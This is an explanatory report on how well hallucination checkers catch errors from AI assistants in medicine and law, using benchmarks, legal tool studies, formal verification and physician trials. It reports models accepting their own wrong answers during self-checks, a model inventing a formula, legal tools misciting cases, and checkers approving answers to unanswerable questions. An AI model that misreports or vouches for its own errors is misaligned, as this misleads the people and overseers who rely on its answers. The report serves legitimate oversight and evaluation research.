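On an evenly split test set, flagging every answer would score 0.667, which is better than GPT-4o did on the hard cases without the abstract. Part of this drop is expected, because hard cases are defined as those that fooled language models. But models that weren't used to select the cases also did worse on the hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.679 on easy cases to 0.372 on hard ones, so an answer that fools several models tends to fool others.

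To find out what made a wrong answer hard to detect, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 wrong answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. Groups that fooled the models had an average cosine similarity of 0.715 to the true answer, compared with 0.696 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant but small, so it supports the second hypothesis only weakly.

*MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used errors much closer to the truth. GPT-4o altered one detail in each of 646 correct medical answers, for example by changing "with head injuries" to "without head injuries". Half of the altered answers score at least 0.95 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording two texts share in the same order.

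Closeness to the correct answer did not seem to make errors harder to catch. A language model that checked the answers against evidence caught 73% of single-word changes and 60% of changes longer than ten words. Overall, the number of changed words was unrelated to whether the model caught the error. The kind of change mattered more. The model caught 82% of reversed comparisons (such as "higher" for "lower"), 76% of changed numbers, 66% of swapped names and terms, and 59% of negations.

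The two results may conflict less than they seem. Nearly all of MedFabric's errors are close to the truth, so closeness varies too little to make much difference to the results. The checker also had evidence, and one changed number is easy to find by comparing the text with a source. The models that sorted MedHallu's cases into easy and hard had to rely on memory, and a nearly correct answer is more convincing when there is no source to check. Giving GPT-4o the abstract narrowed its performance gap between easy and hard cases from 0.22 to 0.14.

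Neither study compares medical errors with errors in other fields. A bus timetable can also be wrong by a single digit.

### Shortcuts in the test data

MedHallu also makes detection look easier than it is. People wrote the true answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a classifier can separate them by style. Kwok and colleagues trained two classifiers that did not compare answers with any source. One used only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of function words, and its balanced accuracy was 80.4%. The other used the frequency of words and word pairs, and reached 88.1%.

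For MedFabric, GPT-4o therefore rewrote the true answers before altering them, so that it wrote both versions. Classifiers of the same kinds then scored between 31% and 56%. A DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned on the matched answers gave every answer the same label.

The advertised catch rate of a checker trained or tuned on such data may depend on differences in style between human and machine writing. Those differences can't help in a live system, where the same assistant writes both the right and the wrong answers. The length shortcut in HaluEval's general-knowledge questions shows that such flaws are not specific to medicine.

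For MedFabric, Kwok and colleagues kept only errors that GPT-4o had preferred to the true answer, so a low score for GPT-4o is partly a result of the selection. Two Qwen models that had no part in the selection also did poorly. They were asked to identify the wrong answer in each pair, with the answers shown in both orders. They were right both times for 38% and 41% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

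### Specialist knowledge and the right passage

The next table gives MedFabric results as macro F1, the average of the F1 for wrong answers and the F1 for good ones. Guessing at random scores about 50, and giving every answer the same verdict scores 33.3. A dash means Kwok and colleagues report no result.

| Checker | Right passage | Passage found by search | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
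| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 89.5 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model | 62.4 | – | 51.6 | – |
| BioMistral-7B, tuned on medical text | 40.2 | – | 34.3 | – |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 56.6 | – | – | – |

Without a passage, no checker did much better than guessing. This fits the first hypothesis, since the models evidently didn't know the facts. But a groundedness filter has a passage, and GPT-4o was right about nine times in ten when given the correct one. GPT-4o also did better in MedHallu when it had the abstract. The published scores imply that its catch rate rose from 75% to 87% and, if half of the answers were wrong, that its false-alarm rate fell from 29% to 12%.

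Lacking specialist knowledge therefore hurts a filter less than its scores without a passage suggest, unless the passage it is given is false or outdated.

Medically tuned models did no better than general models at detecting hallucinations in these tests. BioMistral was the weakest language model on MedFabric. In MedHallu, four medically tuned models had an average F1 of 0.522 without the abstract and 0.660 with it, compared with 0.533 and 0.784 for nine general models. These are small models from 2025 or earlier, and tuning on medical text may have made them worse at following the test's instructions, so the result doesn't show that medical knowledge is useless to a checker.

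The entailment model's score of 56.6 should worry an operator more. The model was given the right passage and still did barely better than guessing, so the choice of checker made a large difference even with perfect retrieval. Kwok and colleagues used a model trained on general sentence pairs, and one trained on medical claims might do better.

The paper's abstract compares a score of 91% given the right passage to 35% given a wrong one, but the two figures belong to different models. GPT-4o fell to 47.2 with a wrong passage, and the 35.0 is Qwen3-4B's score. Kwok and colleagues conclude that detectors rely on a wrong passage and are misled by it, but the scores may have a simpler explanation. The wrong passages shared almost no vocabulary with the questions, so they supported neither the true answer nor the altered one. A strict groundedness check should flag both, and a checker that gave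 98% of answers, right or wrong, the same verdict would score 35. If this is what happened, an unrelated passage makes detectors flag true answers rather than miss altered ones.

The distinction also limits the remedy that Kwok and colleagues propose. They withheld a verdict whenever the question and passage shared too few distinctive words. When half of the passages were wrong, this raised macro F1 from 61.0 to 74.2 while the checker still judged half of the answers. The remedy works because unrelated passages are easy to recognize, but an outdated guideline uses the same words as the current one and would pass.

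People did no better than the models did without a passage. Three annotators each judged which answer was wrong in 120 pairs, with the differing words highlighted, and their majority verdict scored 53.3. They were people with biomedical training, although the abstract calls them expert clinicians, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that licensed clinicians would give a firmer estimate. The annotators saw only a short extract, which often lacked the fact they needed to decide, so their score reflects the extract as much as their ability. A hospital that asks a pharmacist to review flagged answers should provide the whole guideline.

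### Judging answers about medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison between medicine and other subjects. It studied models that answer questions about images and then check their own answers. Five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on two medical collections than on two collections of everyday images.

Jin and colleagues cite this gap as a reason to study medicine but don't claim that the subject caused it. The medical questions may have been harder for these models or had a different format. Difficulty alone may not explain the gap, though, because Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the catch rate in their tests on text.

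The main experiment tested six small open models on five medical collections. Each model answered a question about a scan or other image, then judged in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. They also rejected about 19% of their right answers (calculated from the published averages).

The researchers also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's wrong answers were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for the judge's own. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a judge accepts 60% of another model's wrong answers, the odds are 1.5. Odds 2.3 times higher would mean it accepts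 78% of its own, and odds 8.5 times higher would mean it accepts 93%.

Some of this is the models' general preference for their own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers on average, but the difference was clear for only three of the six models.

Answering the question afresh didn't help much. When a model solved a question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues therefore designed a repair, called MirageCheck, for answers that the model has already accepted:

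1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a shadow is on the left or the right.
2. In a fresh conversation, the model receives the image and the narrow question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. In another conversation, the model receives this observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that fits. The original answer passes only if the model picks it.

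The repair raised the catch rate from 29% to 55% on the per-model averages, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from about 19% to about 36%. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 points lower than with the best alternative method on these averages, and 19.4 points lower on another set in the same paper. The repair takes about nine model calls per answer. On the hardest collection, balanced accuracy stayed near 52%, slightly below the alternative's, so the repair mostly made the model reject more answers there.

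False acceptance also undermines systems that use a checker's verdict to improve an answer. When Jin and colleagues let each model revise its answer over five rounds of its own feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the repair, accuracy ended at 41.3%, so better feedback prevented the loss but produced almost no gain.

The 71% figure shouldn't be applied to a text filter. The six models were small, none of them frontier models, and each had to recognize a finding in an image with no written source to compare it against. That task is closer to MedFabric's test without a passage than to checking a dose against a guideline.

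The preference for a model's own errors is more likely to carry over to text, because text models also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. A hospital that uses one model to write and check answers should measure how often the check catches that model's own errors. Repeated solving may also fail on text, because a second attempt at the whole question can go wrong in the same way. A narrow question ("which line of the guideline applies to moderate kidney impairment?") gives the checker something specific to compare, though Jin and colleagues didn't test this on documents.

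### Legal authority and exceptions

Law is a better test of the effect of exceptions, because whether a statement is right often depends on the court and the date. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal research tools between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI answered about 20% accurately and hallucinated on just over one in six, but most of its answers were refusals or lacked citations. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after these tests.

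These error rates describe whole products, not their filters alone. LexisNexis advertised at least five checkpoints for every prompt, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, advertised "checks and balances". The errors got past whatever checks the companies used. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other errors the checks stopped, so we can't calculate what share they caught.

Many of the errors came with a real citation that didn't support the claim. They would challenge a checker in different ways:

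- Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court decided. A good comparison with the opinion should catch this.
- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion does describe the law, but the court struck it down in the same case. A checker that received only the passage describing the law would pass the answer.
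- Westlaw's tool said that a court had recognized players' rights to what they created in the game *Second Life*. The opinion contains nearly the same words, but they report an announcement by the company being sued.
- Lexis+ AI presented a rule from an earlier case, *Arturo D.*, as current law. The case that it cited in support was the one that overturned the rule.

In the last three, the source contains the wording but gives it a different legal status. To catch such errors, a checker has to identify who is speaking in a passage and whether a later decision, or a later page of the same decision, overrides it. This is reasonable evidence that legal documents can give rise to errors that a simple comparison misses, but it doesn't show how often a current judge model would miss them.

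The results by type of question support the third hypothesis less well. Hallucination rates were only slightly higher for questions that depended on a jurisdiction or date, and they were still high for general questions such as those in bar exams. Exceptions may still matter within general questions, but the study wasn't designed to measure that.

An automatic check may have made some errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's database marked as no longer good law. If so, the check left the false statement in place but omitted the citation that could have helped a reader spot the error.

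### Disputed labels and borrowed thresholds

Experts don't always agree on which answers are wrong. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person independently label 48 of the legal answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, and the new labels matched the originals in 85.4% of cases. MedFabric's three annotators agreed less, and Kwok and colleagues had to settle 73 of the 120 pairs by going back to the full source documents. They confirmed a factual error in 85.8% of the supposedly wrong answers, and most of the rest were plausible additions that the evidence neither stated nor contradicted.

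Annotators also disagree outside expert fields. FaithBench's annotators struggled to agree on ordinary summaries. The errors are subtle in both settings. Expert fields differ more clearly in the cost of resolving disagreements, since an operator has to hire someone qualified to settle a dispute about a dose.

Even a small rate of labelling mistakes can badly distort a test when most answers are good. In the earlier example, 400 of 10,000 answers are wrong. If reviewers mislabel 2% of the 9,600 good answers as wrong, 592 answers are labelled wrong, 192 of them by mistake. A filter that flagged exactly the 400 real errors would then appear to catch only 68% of the errors.

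There is good evidence that checkers and thresholds transfer badly between datasets, but they also do so when the stakes are low. Most of Kotte's failed transfers were on tasks outside medicine and law, and the Deepchecks product did worst on a client's technical support questions, which do not seem to be the most dangerous use of a language model.

Kwok and colleagues trained three small classifiers on medical errors other than fabrications, then tested them on fabrications. One classifier's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.91. The other two fell from 0.71 and 0.87 to 0.33, the score a classifier would get by giving every answer the same verdict. Both sets of data were medical, so training a checker on data from the right field doesn't guarantee that it will learn to detect the right errors.

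High stakes could make the problem worse indirectly. If expert labels are too expensive, a hospital may keep the threshold that a vendor tuned on everyday questions. The hospital can change that decision by budgeting for labels, without waiting for a better checker.

### Where such fields are easier to check

Filters also have some advantages in medicine and law. A hospital can name one guideline as the one in force, and a legal publisher keeps a database of which decisions later courts have overruled. Nobody keeps a similar register for which laptop to buy or whether a beach is pleasant in May. Many of the facts that are most dangerous to get wrong are also values with a fixed place in a record, such as a maximum dose, a filing deadline or an account balance, which makes them suitable for checking with simple rules.

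Some results show no sign that errors are harder to detect when they are more dangerous. In MedFabric, changed numbers and doses were among the errors that a model caught most often. In MedHallu, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 68% of cases about chemicals and drugs, 57% of those about diseases and 54% of those about psychiatric conditions. A mistake about a drug can do serious harm, yet chemicals and drugs were the easiest of the five largest categories. The psychiatric figure comes from only about 67 questions, so the exact order is uncertain.

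These advantages help only if the operator uses them fully. In the Lexis+ AI answer about abortion law, the cited case carried a positive mark in the publisher's database, although the precedent it describes had been overruled. A filter that looked up only the cited case would have passed the answer. To catch the error, it would have to look up every case the answer relies on.

Professional users may catch errors that a filter misses. Kim and colleagues point out that people can often recognize errors about everyday matters, while patients may lack the knowledge to judge medical advice. A filter that is adequate for a hospital's staff can therefore be unsafe for its patients. But professionals still have to check the right source, and they may not question an outdated dose that was standard last year.

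### How many answers a test needs

The more harm an error can do, the lower the miss rate an operator should demand, which takes a larger test to confirm.

Suppose a filter flags every one of *n* known errors. If its true miss rate were *m* and misses were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Claiming with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *m* requires an *n* large enough to bring this chance below 5%. For a miss rate of 1%, that takes 299 errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495.

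If 4% of the assistant's answers are wrong, experts have to review about 299/0.04 = 7,475 answers to find 299 wrong ones.

| Miss rate to rule out | Known errors needed, with no misses | Answers to review, if 4% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 725 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,475 |
| 1% | 299 | 7,475 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 74,875 |

At five minutes per answer, reading the answers in the third row would take about 623 hours. At $50 an hour, the rate Kwok and colleagues paid their annotators, one reading would cost about $31,000. Doctors would charge more, and a second reading to catch labelling mistakes would double the cost.

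The test is also hard to pass. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed 1%, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 errors. If the operator decides in advance to allow one miss, the test needs 473 known errors, or about 11,800 reviewed answers. Rejecting a poor filter takes far fewer known errors. Ten misses among the first 50 rule out a 1% miss rate, and most of the checkers tested so far would fail about that quickly.

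A single figure for all errors isn't enough either. In the example of 10,000 answers, only 150 of the 400 wrong answers agreed with the retrieved context. To support a 1% miss rate for those errors alone, the operator would need 299 of them and would have to review about 20,000 answers to find them. The reviewers would also have to check each answer against current guidance and the patient's circumstances, not just the retrieved passages.

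Reviewing only flagged answers saves most of the work but can't measure misses, because every miss is among the answers that passed. Public benchmarks don't remove the need for local testing. MedFabric's held-out set contains 259 wrong answers, so even a perfect score on it would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1.2%, and only for errors that GPT-4o wrote on request.

An operator can likewise produce known errors with little effort by having a model alter correct answers. If the hospital does this with its own guidelines, the altered answers should at least have the same author and style as the originals. They are useful for finding weaknesses, such as a checker that misses negations. But the catch rate on altered answers applies to the hospital's real errors only if the assistant makes the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, and the hospital can learn those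 proportions only by reviewing real answers.

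## What to add when the filter is not enough

Adding a second checker that reads the same texts helps little, because it misses most of the errors the first one misses. To stop those errors, an operator has to change which documents the assistant can use, supply missing facts about the user, restrict what the model may write, or involve a person who can look beyond those texts.

### Controlling the sources

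The most direct way to prevent outdated answers is to keep outdated documents out of the search. For each document, the operator records the version, the dates when it applies, the place or group it covers, and any document that replaces it. The search software then excludes documents that are no longer in force or apply only to another jurisdiction. If the hospital had marked its old guideline as no longer in force, the search could have returned the 10 mg limit or nothing, but not the 20 mg line.

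The software should apply the dates itself, because the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested made little use of dates unless the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying. In the toaster case, the company can likewise look up the customer's enrolment and search only the terms that apply.

The main expense of source control is staff time, because somebody has to withdraw each document as soon as a new one replaces it. A register with gaps can do harm, as Shah and colleagues found when judges trusted an incomplete record. Source control also can't detect a misprint in a current guideline. Some users, such as a lawyer whose case concerns events in 2019, need old versions, so the operator should keep an archive that the software searches only on request.

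### Searching again for evidence

A checker can run its own search instead of relying on the passages the assistant received. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, tested a different approach, which was to clean up the results of the first search. They used scientific questions with ten supplied documents each. Their system dropped weak passages before the model wrote its answer, then removed citations that didn't support the claims. Across 47 questions, the share of claims that the cited documents supported rose from 74.1% to 75.8%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Neither step could add a document that was missing from the original ten.

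An independent search should use a different query and, if possible, a different collection, such as a national register of current guidelines. A query built from the answer's words ("20 mg moderate kidney impairment") will tend to return text that agrees with the answer. A query for the latest dosing guidance on the drug is more likely to find the 10 mg limit.

This requires an extra search and usually an extra model call for every answer. It fails if the new guideline is missing from both collections, and it can flag a correct answer if it finds another hospital's limit.

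### Checking for omitted exceptions

For the patient on drug B, the operator can add a separate model call that looks only for omissions by checking each exception in the passages. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that described the types of error caught most omissions but also raised some false alarms. Checking each exception separately may raise fewer, since most won't apply to the patient, but the experiment didn't test this.

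The doctor may not mention drug B, so the hospital can add a field for other medicines to the question form, or fill that field in from the patient's record. Using the record fails when it is incomplete.

### Quotations and approved values

An operator can also limit the assistant to quoting its sources. Software can confirm a quotation by exact matching, and the reader sees "moderate kidney impairment" next to "20 mg". Quoting prevents the assistant from merging rules or drawing unsupported inferences, but it can still choose the wrong line or copy a misprint. Quoting also works only for questions that can be answered in a few lines.

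A stricter option is to take every value from a database of approved figures. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tests this for business reports. A language model turns a question such as "What was service revenue last month?" into a database query. Approved definitions specify the formula and which records count, and an access rule specifies which records the user may see. Before the query runs, ordinary code checks it against these rules and returns any violations to the model, which has up to three chances to fix them.

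All results in the table come from running Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 questions about invented car-dealer data. The last column covers only the questions that needed a query.

| What the system had | Required filter missing | Access rule broken | Right value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database structure only | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Approved definitions | 0% | 35% | 50% |
| Definitions, access rule and code checks | 0% | 0% | 95% |

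Pillai concludes that preventing access violations requires an explicit rule enforced by code. But the systems without code checks never received the access rule, so this comparison can't separate the effect of enforcing the rule from the effect of telling the model about it. Approved definitions alone eliminated missing filters, and the code sent back only 9 of 82 queries. The same checks scored the results, so any violation they couldn't detect would have counted as a success.

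In a harder test, Pillai wrote 40 adversarial questions about US vehicle-safety data and ran the full system three times with each of four models. The checks found no missing filters or access violations in any run. But the code left the models to decide whether to decline questions about undefined measures, and they declined correctly in 71% to 86% of the cases where they should have. Opus 4.8 invented a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs.

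Answers that followed the rules could still be wrong. Llama-3.3-70B produced the right value for only 25% of the adversarial questions, compared with an average of 32% for the two simplest systems without code checks. In the main test, the full system used about five times as many tokens as the simplest one and took 1.3 times as long. Someone also has to write and maintain the definitions.

In the dosing assistant, code could require every dose to come from the current table. This would stop "400 mg", but the model could still get 40 mg by selecting the row for adults in general. The row should therefore depend on the kidney function in the patient's record. This approach needs structured data, because rules that search free text, like those in HALO, perform close to chance.

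### Encoding a policy as logical rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks turn a whole policy into logic. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how the operator uploads a document, language models extract variables and rules from it, and the operator then reviews and tests the result.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* divides the check on each answer into two steps:

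1. **Translate.** Several language models turn the question and answer into premises and claims that use the policy's variables. A confidence score shows how many of the translations agree.
2. **Validate.** A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can be true together, compares the premises and claims with the rules.

AWS describes only the second step as mathematically sound, and warns that the first may contain errors.

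Suppose the dosing guideline becomes three rules. A patient on drug B may not take any dose. A patient with moderate kidney impairment may not take more than 20 mg. A patient with moderate kidney impairment who doesn't take drug B may take up to 20 mg. If the translations are correct, the solver should return these results:

| Question and answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Moderate impairment; "up to 40 mg" (answer 3) | INVALID |
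| Moderate impairment, takes drug B; "up to 20 mg" (answer 5) | INVALID |
| Moderate impairment, doesn't take drug B; "up to 20 mg" | VALID |
| Moderate impairment, other drugs not mentioned; "up to 20 mg" | SATISFIABLE |

SATISFIABLE means the claim could be true or false, and the service returns a scenario for each. The check can detect that a relevant condition is missing, which comparing the answer with the passage usually can't do. But every short answer will get SATISFIABLE unless the doctor mentions all the relevant conditions.

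The proof covers only what the rules contain. If the rules come from the old guideline, the solver will confirm the outdated "up to 20 mg" and cite the rules that support it. If the policy has no variable for drug B, answer 5 could also come back VALID, with the drug listed as an untranslated premise. In a similar example from AWS, a student's claim that they can submit homework late passes because the policy has no variable for a fake doctor's note. The service only reports its findings, so the operator's software has to decide whether to block the answer.

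#### What the 99% refers to

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). The developers' own paper reports a similar figure with a much narrower meaning. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as

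soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions.

They tested questions about policy documents, using rules that no person had reviewed. The table gives the share of answers that each checker approved.

| Checker | Bad answers approved, of 558 | Good answers approved, of 1,131 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, three translations must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |
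| Three LLM judges, all must agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 (21.1%) | 976 (86.3%) |

The strictest version has a catch rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 85%. Only 42% of its verdicts were right, and with that false-alarm rate it cannot have detected 99% of the correct responses. A filter would have 100% soundness if it rejected everything, and 96% if it approved everything when only 4% of answers were wrong.

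An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval is worse than a referral to a person or another attempt at the answer. This is reasonable for a small number of high-stakes decisions, but an assistant that handles many requests would need many reviewers. They also made most of the bad answers by mechanically removing, negating or merging conditions, and acknowledge that real errors may differ.

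#### Where translation fails

The service can go wrong when it first turns the document into rules. In one case study, Ryanair's refund policy began by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and listed exceptions in a later section. The automatic translation missed the link between the two sections, so the service classed a correct answer about denied boarding as IMPOSSIBLE.

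After several hours of human revision, the number of good answers approved rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and bad answers approved fell from 2 to 0 out of 18. The revisers had access to about two thirds of the tests while they worked. Even if they had seen none of them, approving 0 of 18 bad answers would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 15% of bad answers would be approved.

Translations can agree and still be wrong. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) studied rules for cloud security, such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One model may take this to require any valid credential, and another may take it to require a specific security protocol. Choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of the 20 cases that experts judged. Their own method, which orders the candidate translations by logical strength, was safe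 in all 20. In a further 152 cases they found at least three unsafe choices. Amazon's service is stricter than a majority vote, since by default all three translations must agree, but the models can still share a misreading.

An operator can also test a formal translation by turning it back into ordinary language, formalizing it again, and comparing the two formal versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, applies this test to statutes. A mismatch reveals a problem, but a match is evidence of a faithful translation, not proof.

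With three translations, each check adds 5 to 15 seconds on average. The service works only in English, and people may need to correct tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions.

### Declining to answer

The assistant can decline when no current source settles the question. Code should enforce this where it can, for example by stopping the assistant when the search finds no guideline in force. GROUND's results show that models are less reliable when the decision is left to them.

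Asking a model to revise its answer until a checker approves it makes this worse. An and colleagues' test set included 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. After up to ten revisions, the strict logical check had approved an answer to one of them, and a panel of three LLM judges, who all had to agree, had approved answers to nine. Three checkers that were more lenient approved an answer to all 14.

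When the assistant declines, the user may miss a good answer. Declining can also make a system look worse in tests. Michaels and Johnson note that refusals score poorly on common measures of relevance and word overlap, even when the documents don't contain the answer. And the assistant can decline only if something shows that information is missing. In the fourth dosing answer nothing does, because the outdated guideline appears to settle the question.

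### Whether people catch plausible errors

In principle, an expert reviewer can catch any kind of error by checking the current guideline, reading the patient's record or phoning a colleague. But plausible AI errors mislead trained people too.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The physicians in that group had an average diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants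 in both groups consulted the model.

The recommendations for the other three cases were sound, so the loss on the faulty cases was probably about twice the average. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice. Also, the physicians were making diagnoses, not reviewing answers that a filter had flagged.

A later trial comes close to testing whether a "checked" label lowers vigilance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval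 1.4 to 13.9).

This suggests that a checker's verdict can help on average, although the trial tested both cues together. The average doesn't show what happened when the light was green but the recommendation was wrong, the case that matters most for errors a filter passes.

How well reviewers catch errors also depends on what they are shown. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that a model had extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Participants received either the full article, the three passages that best matched the answer, or a language model's explanation. Those with the passages were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. Those with the explanation were also faster but less likely to detect errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so this result doesn't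 apply to explanations by a neutral judge. The wrong answers conflicted with the article, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers would notice an outdated source.

General warnings do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. In one, the warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better and improved error detection in three kinds of task.

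Giving people a way to check answers isn't enough either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still relied too much on the chatbot, and some used the chatbot to check its own answer.

A hospital should give its reviewer the source passages, the current guideline and a specific doubt to resolve, such as whether a limit applies to a patient on drug B. Telling users to double-check may not protect the operator legally. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

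### The cheapest remedy for answers 3, 4 and 5

| Answer | Cheapest remedy | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3. "Up to 40 mg" | Include the question in the checker's input | The doctor doesn't mention the kidney impairment, or the checker overlooks it |
| 4. "Up to 20 mg", outdated guideline | Remove the old guideline from the search | Nobody has recorded that a new guideline replaced it |
| 5. "Up to 20 mg", patient takes drug B | Add a model call that compares each exception with the question | The doctor doesn't mention drug B |

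The first remedy adds only a few tokens per answer. For answer 5, a hospital whose prescribing software already checks drug interactions may find it cheaper to connect the assistant to that software.

### The record to keep

To judge its filter, an operator needs to know what the filter passes. The simplest way to find out is to have experts review a random sample of passed answers every month, checking them against current sources and the user's circumstances. The operator should also mix in some flagged answers and hide the filter's verdicts so that they can't influence the reviewers.

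In the earlier example, the filter passed 9,088 answers, of which 160 were wrong. Suppose the hospital audits 500 of the passed answers and finds 9 errors. That is 1.8%, which suggests about 164 errors among all the passed answers. If experts also review the flagged answers and find 240 errors, then

estimated catch rate = 240 / (240 + 164) = 59%.

The margin of error is wide. Nine errors in 500 answers are compatible with a residual error rate of about 0.8% to 3.4%, and so with a catch rate of about 44% to 76%. Combining several months of results narrows these ranges, as long as the system hasn't changed in the meantime. At five minutes per answer, the audit takes about 42 hours.

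For each answer, the log should contain the question, the passages with their version numbers, the versions of the assistant and checker, the score and the threshold. For each error, the reviewer should add the cause, such as an outdated source or an omitted exception. If six of the nine errors came from outdated guidelines, the hospital should spend its money on keeping its sources current rather than on a better checker.

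The operator should also keep a fixed set of test questions and rerun it after any change to the assistant, the checker, a prompt, the search or the documents. AWS lets customers save such tests for their logical policies. The operator should also run the tests on a schedule, because a hosted model can behave differently from one month to the next, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when checking citations. The expected answers need updating too, because once the hospital adopts the 10 mg limit, a test with 20 mg as its expected answer will mark the correct answer as an error.
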